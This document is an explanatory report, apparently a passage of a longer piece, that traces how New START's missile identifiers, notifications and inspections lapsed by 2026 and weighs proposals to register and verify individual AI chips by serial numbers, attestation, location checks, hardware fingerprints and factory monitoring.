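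The two sides also applied different standards. Defense Secretary Robert Gates wrote to the Senate that Russia could not achieve "militarily significant cheating", both because of the treaty's verification and because American forces could survive an attack and add warheads of their own. He did not promise that inspectors would find every extra missile. The critics wanted verification alone to reveal a hidden force, and they thought it should become stricter as the number of legal weapons fell, because each hidden weapon would then matter more.

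The Senate Foreign Relations Committee sided with the supporters. In its report, which the Center quotes, the committee expected the United States to gradually get a sense of each missile's "deployment and maintenance routine". Identifiers made this possible, because without them a missile back from repair would look like any other of its type. The Senate consented to the treaty on 22 December 2010.

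### The record of inspections and messages

Each country used all 18 of its inspections in the treaty's first year, which ended in February 2012. By that June, the two had exchanged more than 2,500 notifications. Russia had also exhibited the RS-24, a new mobile multiple-warhead missile that American officials had not been able to examine before.

The Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working* gives totals of 328 inspections and 19,852 notifications ten years after the signing. The two sides together could make 36 inspections a year, or 324 in the nine full treaty years before inspections stopped in March 2020, so they must have used nearly all of their quota. At ten Type One inspections a year, American inspectors would still have read the unique identifiers of only about 90 deployed missiles in that time, plus those of missiles in storage and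 repair.

By 1 February 2023 the number of notifications had risen to 25,449, an average of almost six a day since the treaty began, while the number of inspections was still 328. In just under three years, Russia and the United States had sent each other about 5,600 notifications, but neither had been able to check any identifier on a weapon.

Public documents contain little about whether the numbers matched. Gottemoeller's 2012 testimony mentions no disputed identifier, and neither does the State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), although it lists Russian violations in detail. This is weak evidence that there were no problems, because the numbers and the inspectors' findings were confidential and the 2025 report has a classified annex.

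The disputes that became public were about other issues. Under START, they included the size of Russia's warhead covers and Russia's refusal to let inspectors measure some SS-24 canisters. Under New START, Russia objected to how the United States converted some of its weapons, and the United States had questions about new kinds of Russian strategic arms.

### How the exchanges stopped

The system came apart in stages over three years:

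| Period | Inspections | Russian lists and notifications | American lists and notifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2011 to March 2020 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| March 2020 to 28 February 2023 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 28 February to 31 May 2023 | No | No | Notifications, but no new six-monthly list |
| 1 June 2023 to 5 February 2026 | No | No | Only launch and exercise notices under other agreements |

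The two governments agreed to the first pause in inspections because of the COVID-19 pandemic. In June 2022 the United States decided not to renew the pause, and on 8 August it told Russia that it intended to carry out an inspection. Russia responded the next day by temporarily exempting its sites from inspection. It then postponed a Bilateral Consultative Commission meeting planned for that November. According to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding the Dispute Over New START*, the State Department accused Moscow of misusing the treaty's exemption rule and failing to reschedule the meeting within 45 days.

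President Vladimir Putin announced the suspension on 21 February 2023, and a week later Russia stopped sending data and notifications. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and, as a countermeasure, withheld its own list of forces as of 1 March, including their identifiers. The last complete lists therefore described the two forces as they stood around the start of September 2022.

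The United States kept reporting individual changes for three more months. It stopped on 1 June, when it announced further steps in the State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023). Reuters reported that these steps included withholding telemetry, the data a missile transmits in flight, and the locations of missiles and launchers. The Arms Control Association's *Russia to Consider U.S. Arms Control Proposal* describes the missing messages as day-to-day reports on the status and location of weapons. The United States continued to announce missile launches and major exercises under separate agreements.

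### What an old list is worth

A list of missile identification numbers goes out of date one entry at a time. If the database showed a Russian missile on a launcher at a certain base in February 2023, three years later the missile might be at the same base, in a repair plant or cut into pieces, and the United States would have no Russian message indicating which.

In 2024, for example, the United States destroyed or used up six Minuteman missiles and the first stages of eight Trident SLBMs. Unless Moscow learned of this another way, its copy of the American list would still have included 14 missiles that no longer existed.

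An old list is also less useful for catching a violation. While Russia was reporting every new missile, a number missing from the database needed an explanation. Now it might belong to a missile that Russia has built openly since 2023. A copied number would also be harder to detect if the original missile had been destroyed without Russia reporting it, because the number would still look valid. If inspections resume, the two sides will have to start with a new exchange of complete data, as they did in 2011.

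Satellites can still count launchers, submarines and bombers. Gottemoeller (2025), in *Testimony before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on an "Arms Race 2.0"*, said that the United States now got its knowledge of Russia's strategic forces from national technical means, and that Russia had not started to build up beyond the treaty's limits.

Warheads are harder to count by satellite. The State Department judged with high confidence that Russia had not gone far over any limit in 2024, but thought it might have slightly exceeded the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads for part of the year. It said satellites alone could not provide the twice-yearly warhead totals, the number of warheads on each missile at an inspected base, or the notifications when missiles were loaded onto or removed from launchers. It added that full reporting would have reduced its uncertainty but not removed it.

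Two days before the treaty expired, Gottemoeller (2026), in *Strategic Competition in an Unconstrained, Post-New START Treaty Environment*, told senators that Russia had stayed within all three limits and that national technical means had confirmed its deployments. This agrees with the State Department's report on missiles and launchers, but claims more about warheads than the department was willing to. An issue brief from Deep Cuts, a group of American, German and Russian specialists, had predicted that without notifications and inspections, each side would grow less sure that the other was keeping to the warhead limit.

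The 2010 dispute had thus focused on the wrong danger, at least for these years. Critics had worried most about a secret force of mobile missiles, but the doubt American officials reported was about a few extra warheads on missiles they already knew of. The critics may still have been right about secret missiles, since a well-hidden force would not appear in an unclassified report.

### Expiry and talk of a successor

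On 22 September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the treaty's limits for a year after it expired, but the offer did not bring back the data, notifications or inspections. President Donald Trump told reporters it sounded like "a good idea", but the United States never formally replied, and New START expired on 5 February 2026. Trump wrote that day that the two countries should negotiate a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" instead. Russian officials said on 11 February that Russia would observe the limits as long as the United States did, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026). In the podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months.

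Satellites lost a legal protection on the same day. Since 1972 the two countries had promised in successive treaties not to interfere with each other's national technical means, such as satellites. Gottemoeller had warned in December that this promise would lapse with New START, for the first time in more than fifty years. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) noted that the yearly reports to Congress on Russian compliance, which the Senate had demanded in 2010, were no longer compulsory.

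Six months later there were still no negotiations. In August a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that the two countries had no dialogue on the subject and that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, "How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good", 2026). In late September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that talks should have begun "yesterday" because they would be long and technical (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

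On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that their joint statement contained no steps towards limits on nuclear arsenals. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) adds that the statement set no timetable for the dialogue.

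The kind of treaty Trump wants would be harder to verify than New START. He wants China to join, but AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) explains that China has less reason to accept limits because it has a little over 600 warheads, while Russia and the United States have more than 5,000 each. China was never a party to START or New START, so there is no earlier list of its missiles to build on. American officials have also considered limiting every type of nuclear warhead, including those in storage and on short-range weapons, which the Congressional Research Service expects would require intrusive verification. Unique identifiers on missiles and bombers would not be enough, because most of those warheads would not be on a numbered missile or bomber.

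Governments could exchange some data without a treaty. The Research Service includes this among the measures that experts have suggested for a period without arms control, along with political promises not to interfere with satellites. Russia and the United States could in principle resume exchanging their six-monthly lists this way, including the identifiers. Each would then have a current list of the other's declared missiles, but no right to send inspectors to check the identifiers on them.

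## Proposals to register individual AI chips

Since 2023, researchers have proposed tracking advanced computer chips in much the same way as missiles. These specialised processors train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), such as the H100, H200 and Blackwell models from the American company Nvidia. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of them, so a government that knew where the chips were would have a good idea of who could train one.

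A chip registry is a record of individual chips and of who holds each one. Most of the proposals would work roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer enters each new chip in the registry, with its type, its identifier and its first owner.
2. Anyone who sells, moves or scraps the chip reports it, and the registry's keeper updates the entry.
3. Inspectors at a data centre read the identifiers of some of the chips and compare them with the entries for that site.

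Some authors want a registry to help enforce American export controls, which have restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Others want one for a treaty on AI under which the United States and China would check each other's chips. Neither kind of registry exists yet. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, September 2026) recommends that the US government create one for exports.

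### The first proposals

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) designed a system for checking compliance with rules on large training runs. Each chip would occasionally save part of the model it was training, and inspectors would examine a random sample of chips for signs of a forbidden run. They could not draw a fair sample without a list of all the chips, so Shavit proposed a "chip owner directory".

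The directory would begin at the factories. In 2023, fewer than two dozen worldwide could make chips of the necessary quality. Each company that handled a chip or its unfinished parts would be responsible for them, including any that went missing, until it passed them on. The directory would then link the final owner to an identifier burned into the chip, and the owner would report any resale or damage.

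Later that year the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, made a narrower proposal, covering only exports. According to CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces American export controls, could not reliably tell where exported chips ought to be. CNAS wanted BIS to build a registry and pick identifiers from it at random every two weeks. The owners would have to send those chips to a nearby US government office by a deadline too short to ship them from China. Staff would check each chip's identifier, look for tampering and send the chip back within a day or two.

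CNAS used the same kind of sampling calculation as Fetter and Garwin. If smugglers had taken 10,000 of a million registered chips, 229 random requests would have a 90 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Doing this every six months would take about 460 requests a year. If smugglers had taken 10,000 of ten million registered chips, BIS would need about ten times as many requests.

This test requires owners to produce the chips on the list. It can expose a registered chip that has disappeared, but not a chip that was never on the list. To find unregistered chips, inspectors have to check the chips in the data centre against the list. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, described an inspection system for chips that would include both checks.

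### Proposals, bills and tools in 2026

The most detailed treaty text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants governments to prevent the development of AI far more capable than people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would give each country 120 days to move its chips into declared data centres and submit a register of them. The register would list each site's chips by type and quantity, with serial numbers or other unique identifiers "where available", and the country would update it at least every 90 days. Groups of chips with no more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would be exempt.

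These rules would be stricter than New START's, which usually let a country move a missile first and report the move within five days. A chip's owner would have to give 14 days' notice and get approval from an international body. A broken chip would still count as working until that body certified its destruction. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes a similar plan, in which an international regime would track every new chip from the factory to a controlled data centre and normally refuse transfers to anyone outside the regime.

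In the United States, the main bill is the Chip Security Act. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed a version in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported chips, meaning some way to detect whether they had gone to a forbidden country. The department could choose electronic location checks or accept audits and inventories at the buyer's site. The committee's version would not create a registry.

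Rehman (2026) objects in a blog post, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, that the bill calls only for "periodic" audits. Rehman disclaims any legal expertise, but the point is a good one, because a data centre that knew the date of its audit could prepare for weeks. New START inspectors named the base they would inspect only after landing in the host country, which left the host little time to rearrange it.

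In mid-November 2026 Congress was still considering whether to include this bill and two other chip-security bills in its annual defence bill. The table shows how far each measure had got by then:

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| International register of chips | Proposal |
| US registry of exported chips, with random requests to produce them | Proposal |
| Chip Security Act | Bill, passed by one House committee |
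| Inventory logs and twice-yearly reports from foreign data centres that BIS has approved in advance | US regulation |
| Nvidia software that estimates a chip's location | Announced, optional for customers |
| Location trackers hidden in some shipments | In use by US agencies, according to Reuters |

The inventory logs come closest to a registry in American law. They apply only to data centres in the Data Center Validated End User programme, and Avellar and Grunewald suggest extending them to other buyers. The hidden trackers follow packages and do not identify chips. SiliconANGLE (2025), relaying the Reuters report, described trackers in server packaging and, in one case, inside the servers themselves.

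A requirement to check chips' locations could lead to a registry anyway. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that a single body know where each chip should be, even after several resales. That body would need an up-to-date list of chips and their holders.

### Serial numbers on stickers

The simplest identifier is a serial number that the manufacturer prints on a chip or server. An inspector can read it by eye, even when the machine is off. But like the painted number on a missile, it is easy to copy or move.

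American prosecutors say that smugglers have already moved serial numbers onto dummy servers. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three men linked to Supermicro, an American server maker, with conspiring to send servers to China. The defendants allegedly filled a warehouse in Southeast Asia with thousands of dummies to replace the real servers (Fortune, 2026). Surveillance cameras allegedly recorded one defendant and another person using a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers and put them on the dummies. According to the prosecutors, the dummies later passed as real in a Commerce Department audit.

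An ordinary sticker can be peeled off intact, unlike the reflective particle tag, which breaks up. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to examine labels for tampering and to expose dummies by checking that the equipment works. They also suggest using printed numbers only as a first check and confirming a chip's identity electronically.

### Secret keys inside the chip

Many advanced chips already contain a secret key, a long number that the manufacturer stores in the hardware. A remote computer can use this key to identify the chip through a process called attestation. The computer sends the chip a random message, the chip uses its key to produce a reply that no other key could have produced, and the computer checks the reply against the manufacturer's records. The key never leaves the chip, and the message is different every time, so a forger cannot reuse old replies.

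No inspector has to open the server or even visit the country. The remote computer can also use the delay before the reply to limit where the chip could be, since no signal travels faster than light. If a reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Several computers in different places can narrow the area further. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends combining these checks, which give a rough location, with a central registry of where each chip should be.

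Estimating a chip's location from its reply times works only when the chip is switched on and connected, so it can't locate chips in a warehouse or on a ship. An owner can also delay the replies to make a chip's location harder to determine. If the estimate is based on ordinary internet speeds, an unusually fast private cable could make a chip seem closer to the remote computers than it is.

A more serious weakness is that an attacker might extract a chip's key. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, point out that Nvidia did not design its system to resist advanced attacks by people with physical access to the chip. Using laboratory tools such as ion beams and laser microscopes, an attacker might be able to read the key and load it into a decoy. The decoy could then respond from the declared data centre while the real chip operated elsewhere. Each chip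 has its own key, so the attacker would have to repeat the extraction for every chip. That might be worthwhile for a government, especially if it found a cheap extraction method.

### Physical differences between chips

Two chips of the same design are never exactly alike, because manufacturing leaves small random variations in the silicon. A physical unclonable function is a circuit or test that turns these variations into a repeatable reading, often called a fingerprint. The variations are already in the chip, so nobody has to apply an identifier. The manufacturer or an inspector would take a reading before the chip was sold, and a remote computer could request another at any time. The reflective particle tag and the ultrasonic tag also rely on random physical variations to identify an object.

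Tee and Happel tested a fingerprint of this kind on 24 H200 GPUs rented from a cloud provider. Their program makes the processing units inside a GPU race to add one to a shared counter. The order in which the units reach the counter differs from chip to chip. The program also takes a starting number, called a seed, which changes how the race runs. An inspector would use a new seed each time so that the owner could not replay an old answer.

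They ran the program ten times on each GPU with each of two seeds, for 480 runs in all. They registered the fingerprints from eight of every ten runs and matched each of the other two to the most similar registered fingerprint. The match was correct 98.8 per cent of the time. When they took two readings and kept the better one, the match was always correct.

These results are promising, but far from what a treaty would need. At an error rate of 1.2 per cent, an inspection of 300 chips would misidentify three or four, whereas BDM had wanted fewer than one error in a million for the reflective particle tag. The second reading removed the errors in this experiment, but with so few GPUs the true error rate could still be as high as 1.5 per cent. The program always picked the closest fingerprint on the list, so the experiment did not show whether it could tell when a chip was not on the list.

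Tee and Happel also did not test whether the fingerprints stay the same after a chip has been moved, heated or used for years. *Hardware-Rooted PUF Fingerprinting for Device-Level Traceability in Knowledge Distillation* (2026) notes that temperature, voltage and ageing can all change such readings. The ultrasonic tag had raised similar doubts. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) found that its fingerprint of a Blackwell GPU stayed stable under heavy load and that an ordinary cloud customer could read it. But that experiment used only two chips, of different models, so it did not show that the method can tell apart two chips of the same model.

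Combining this fingerprint with a location check is also difficult, because each run took about 2.9 seconds. An owner who found a way to make the program 1 per cent faster would save 29 milliseconds, enough to hide a move of more than 4,000 kilometres.

### How chips differ from missiles

| | Missiles under New START | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | At most 700 deployed missiles and bombers on each side, plus stored missiles | Millions |
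| Production | Each missile leaves its factory complete | A few factories make the main parts, and other companies finish the chip |
| Owner | A government | Mostly private companies |
| Resale and repair | No commercial resale; repair at declared sites | Many resellers; routine replacement in data centres |
| Where inspectors find the item | In a silo or submarine, on a vehicle, or in storage | Inside a server |
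| Reading the identifier | By eye, on site | By eye, or over a network |

The number of chips matters more for record-keeping than for inspections, because inspectors can check a random sample but a registry has to record every change. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, which had to replace about 0.45 per cent of them each year. At that rate, a registry of ten million chips would have to record 45,000 replacements a year, not counting sales. By comparison, Russia and the United States exchanged about 25,000 notifications in the first twelve years of New START.

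Chips are also harder to track because they are privately owned. A missile under New START belonged to a government that had agreed to report on it. Nvidia sells some chips directly to users and others to server makers and distributors, who may sell them on to small resellers around the world. American export law still applies after a resale abroad, but Avellar and Grunewald think it may be impractical to follow chips through foreign companies unless those companies' governments help.

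Chips inside servers pose a similar problem to missiles inside canisters. A sticker on a server identifies the server, but does not show whether somebody has replaced the chips inside. To read a number printed on a chip, inspectors may have to ask staff to shut down the server and open it. Attestation, which identifies a chip electronically, avoids this step, but treaty inspectors had no equivalent method for missiles in canisters.

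### Starting the record at the factory

American monitors at the Votkinsk plant made their own record of each new Russian mobile missile as it left. Several authors want to do the same for chips. Scher and colleagues cite the monitoring of missile plants under the INF Treaty as a precedent, and Baker suggests putting monitors at the exits of chip factories.

Few factories would need monitoring. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and most AI chips probably come from two or three of its plants. Two or three companies make most of the special memory that AI chips use. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits on silicon. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that nobody could currently make leading AI chips in a secret factory, because the plant would be too large and complex.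 But China is building its own supply chain, so a treaty would need monitors there too.

Guarding the exits of a chip factory would be harder than at Votkinsk, because a chip is small enough to post. The monitors at Votkinsk could ignore any vehicle too small to hold a missile. Baker therefore proposes putting instruments on the chip-making machines to count what they produce, and checking the factory's purchases of materials. If a factory bought enough silicon for 100,000 chips and reported making 80,000, it would have to account for the difference.

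A chip also leaves the factory unfinished, as part of a wafer, a disc of silicon that holds many chips. Other companies cut up the wafer, add memory, package and test the chips, and mount them in servers. Scher and colleagues propose monitoring all these steps because chips could otherwise go missing between them.

Even a perfect count at the factory would not show who ended up with the chips. CSIS reports that the Chinese company Huawei allegedly obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies. This problem did not arise at Votkinsk, where the only customer for a new ICBM was the Russian government.

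### A sample of 300 chips

Suppose a country has declared ten data centres with 100,000 chips between them, and 1,000 of the chips, or 1 per cent, are not in the registry. Inspectors choose 300 chips at random from all ten sites. The chance that every one of the 300 is registered is 0.99³⁰⁰, so the chance of finding at least one unregistered chip is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

or about 95 per cent. The result would be almost the same if the country had a million chips, as long as 1 per cent were unregistered. Smaller violations are much harder to find. If only 100 of the 100,000 chips were unregistered, the chance would fall to about 26 per cent, and inspectors would need a sample of about 3,000 to bring it back to 95 per cent.

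As in Fetter and Garwin's tank example, the inspectors must be able to choose chips from every site, and copied numbers would make the fraud much harder to find. If the owner put a sticker on each of the 1,000 extra chips with the number of a registered chip at the same site, the sample would have less than a 1 per cent chance of including two chips with the same number. A full count would reveal the extra chips. Attestation would also reveal them, unless the owner had copied the keys too.

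### Data centres that nobody has declared

Suppose the same country also has 20,000 chips in an undeclared building. The inspectors have no chance of finding one of these, because they chose their 300 chips from the declared sites. Checking all 100,000 declared chips would not change that. If they find nothing wrong with the 300, they can be fairly confident that less than 1 per cent of chips are unregistered, but only at the declared sites.

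*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) also argues that monitoring what chips are doing works only to the extent that it covers the total stock of chips. How much of the stock must be covered depends on what the treaty forbids. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips, but running a finished model takes far fewer, so enforcing a treaty that restricted the use of finished models would require finding nearly all the chips.

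Governments would have to look for hidden sites in other ways. Scher and colleagues think that data centres with more than 100,000 H100s or the equivalent are hard to hide because of their size and power consumption, and that intelligence agencies could probably find sites with about 10,000. The researchers are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect that sites with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find.

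A registry that began at the factory could help inspectors search for hidden chips. Suppose factories had made a million chips, inspectors had accounted for 930,000 at declared sites, and owners had proved the destruction of 40,000. The registry would show that 30,000 were missing and who had last held them, but not where they were. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites. A country might then hide its chips in many small buildings.

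### Smuggled chips and chips already sold

Smuggling prompted the American proposals, but it is also an objection to them because it shows how easily chips escape control. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It believes the true volume was larger. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National Security Interests* (2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, a range that shows how little is known about where the chips are.

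A smuggler could register chips to a front company and then send them to China. If BIS asked for one of these chips, the front company could not produce it, but by then the chips would be gone and the company might close. CNAS accepts that a registry would not catch every smuggler. It aimed to detect smuggling on the scale of a large AI cluster and to make smaller operations more expensive. CSET expects location checks to produce leads for investigators, but thinks their shortcomings have received too little attention.

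Chips that owners already have are another gap. Shavit noted in 2023 that companies had sold hundreds of thousands, many without the necessary security features, and that governments might be unable to find them all. Shavit expected these chips to matter less as newer ones became faster, but that takes time, and the stock of unregistered chips keeps growing until a registry begins. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would require countries to declare their existing chips within 120 days. These declarations would depend on the owner's honesty, as START's first list of old missiles did.

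### Privacy, trade secrets and cost

Some critics fear that tracking chips would become a form of government surveillance. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Chip Security Act, replies that the bill would leave the location data with companies, which would notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. This answers the criticism of the bill but not of a government registry, which would need the data continuously. A better defence of a registry is that it would rarely involve private individuals. CNAS suggested exempting purchases of eight chips or fewer, and few people own that many.

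Companies have more to lose from a chip register, because it would show how much computing power each had. Inspectors inside a data centre might also see other things the owner wanted to keep secret. Sending chips to an inspection office avoids the visit, and attestation can confirm a chip's identity and general location without giving anyone access to the software or data on it. A registry might also use Richard Garwin's method for warheads, in which the owner hands over coded entries and reveals only the ones inspectors choose.

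The estimated costs are modest. CNAS put its programme at about $11 million a year, mostly for salaries, and thought that ten times as many inspections would raise the cost by less than a tenth. Avellar and Grunewald cite an estimate of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a network of computers to check locations. CSET considers the cost of location checks "non-trivial" but feasible. BIS has a small budget and old technology, so even a cheap programme might need more money from Congress.

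Removing chips for inspection would disrupt data centres slightly more than CNAS expected. CNAS assumed that about 5 per cent of GPUs fail each year, so it expected the extra removals to be hardly noticeable. At the later study's rate of 0.45 per cent, a data centre with 2,000 GPUs would replace nine a year anyway, and CNAS's programme would add about one more.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said they had put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond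 to requests for comment. Nvidia has announced its own location software, which makes Foster's account easier to believe.

A critic writing in Tech Policy Press argued that a chip's location does not show who is using it. A GPU in Singapore might be serving an American company, or it might be part of a cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. A registry cannot solve this, because somebody in another country can use a chip over the internet while it stays at its registered location. Avellar and Grunewald therefore recommend separate checks on who the customers are and what they do with the chips.

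### What researchers conclude from arms control

Baker studied how governments had verified nuclear treaties and was cautiously optimistic about verifying an AI treaty through hardware. Baker concluded that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than those governments had managed with nuclear weapons. For example, the Soviet Union and the United States had told each other where their missile bases were, which was probably harder than disclosing the location of a data centre. Baker also found no known major failure in the strongest nuclear verification systems, which include those of START and New START.

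Baker defines unique identifiers as features that are hard to counterfeit quickly and gives the numbers on missiles as an example, but neither START nor New START required those numbers to be hard to copy. A chip registry that relied on stickers would therefore also need advance declarations and short-notice inspections like those in the treaties.

Baker also describes failures in nuclear verification. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear plants to check that countries are not diverting material to weapons. Its early inspections concentrated on declared plants and repeatedly missed secret ones, most seriously in Iraq. Governments then gave the agency more power to look elsewhere. Baker's plan for chips therefore includes satellites, informants, and inspections of suspicious undeclared buildings.

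*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) is more sceptical of the comparison. Nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that experts on both sides can check, and no comparable measurement can show in advance whether an AI system will cause harm. This is a serious objection to a treaty about what AI systems can do, but a weaker one to a registry, which only has to establish where the chips are.

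To prepare, Baker recommends developing ways to inspect chips without revealing their owners' secrets and setting up a limited verification system that governments could expand later. Nuclear inspections grew this way, as the United States and the Soviet Union tried them on intermediate-range missiles before applying them to long-range ones. Avellar and Grunewald see a similar role for export controls, because if BIS began checking exported chips now, it would learn which methods work before a treaty depended on them.
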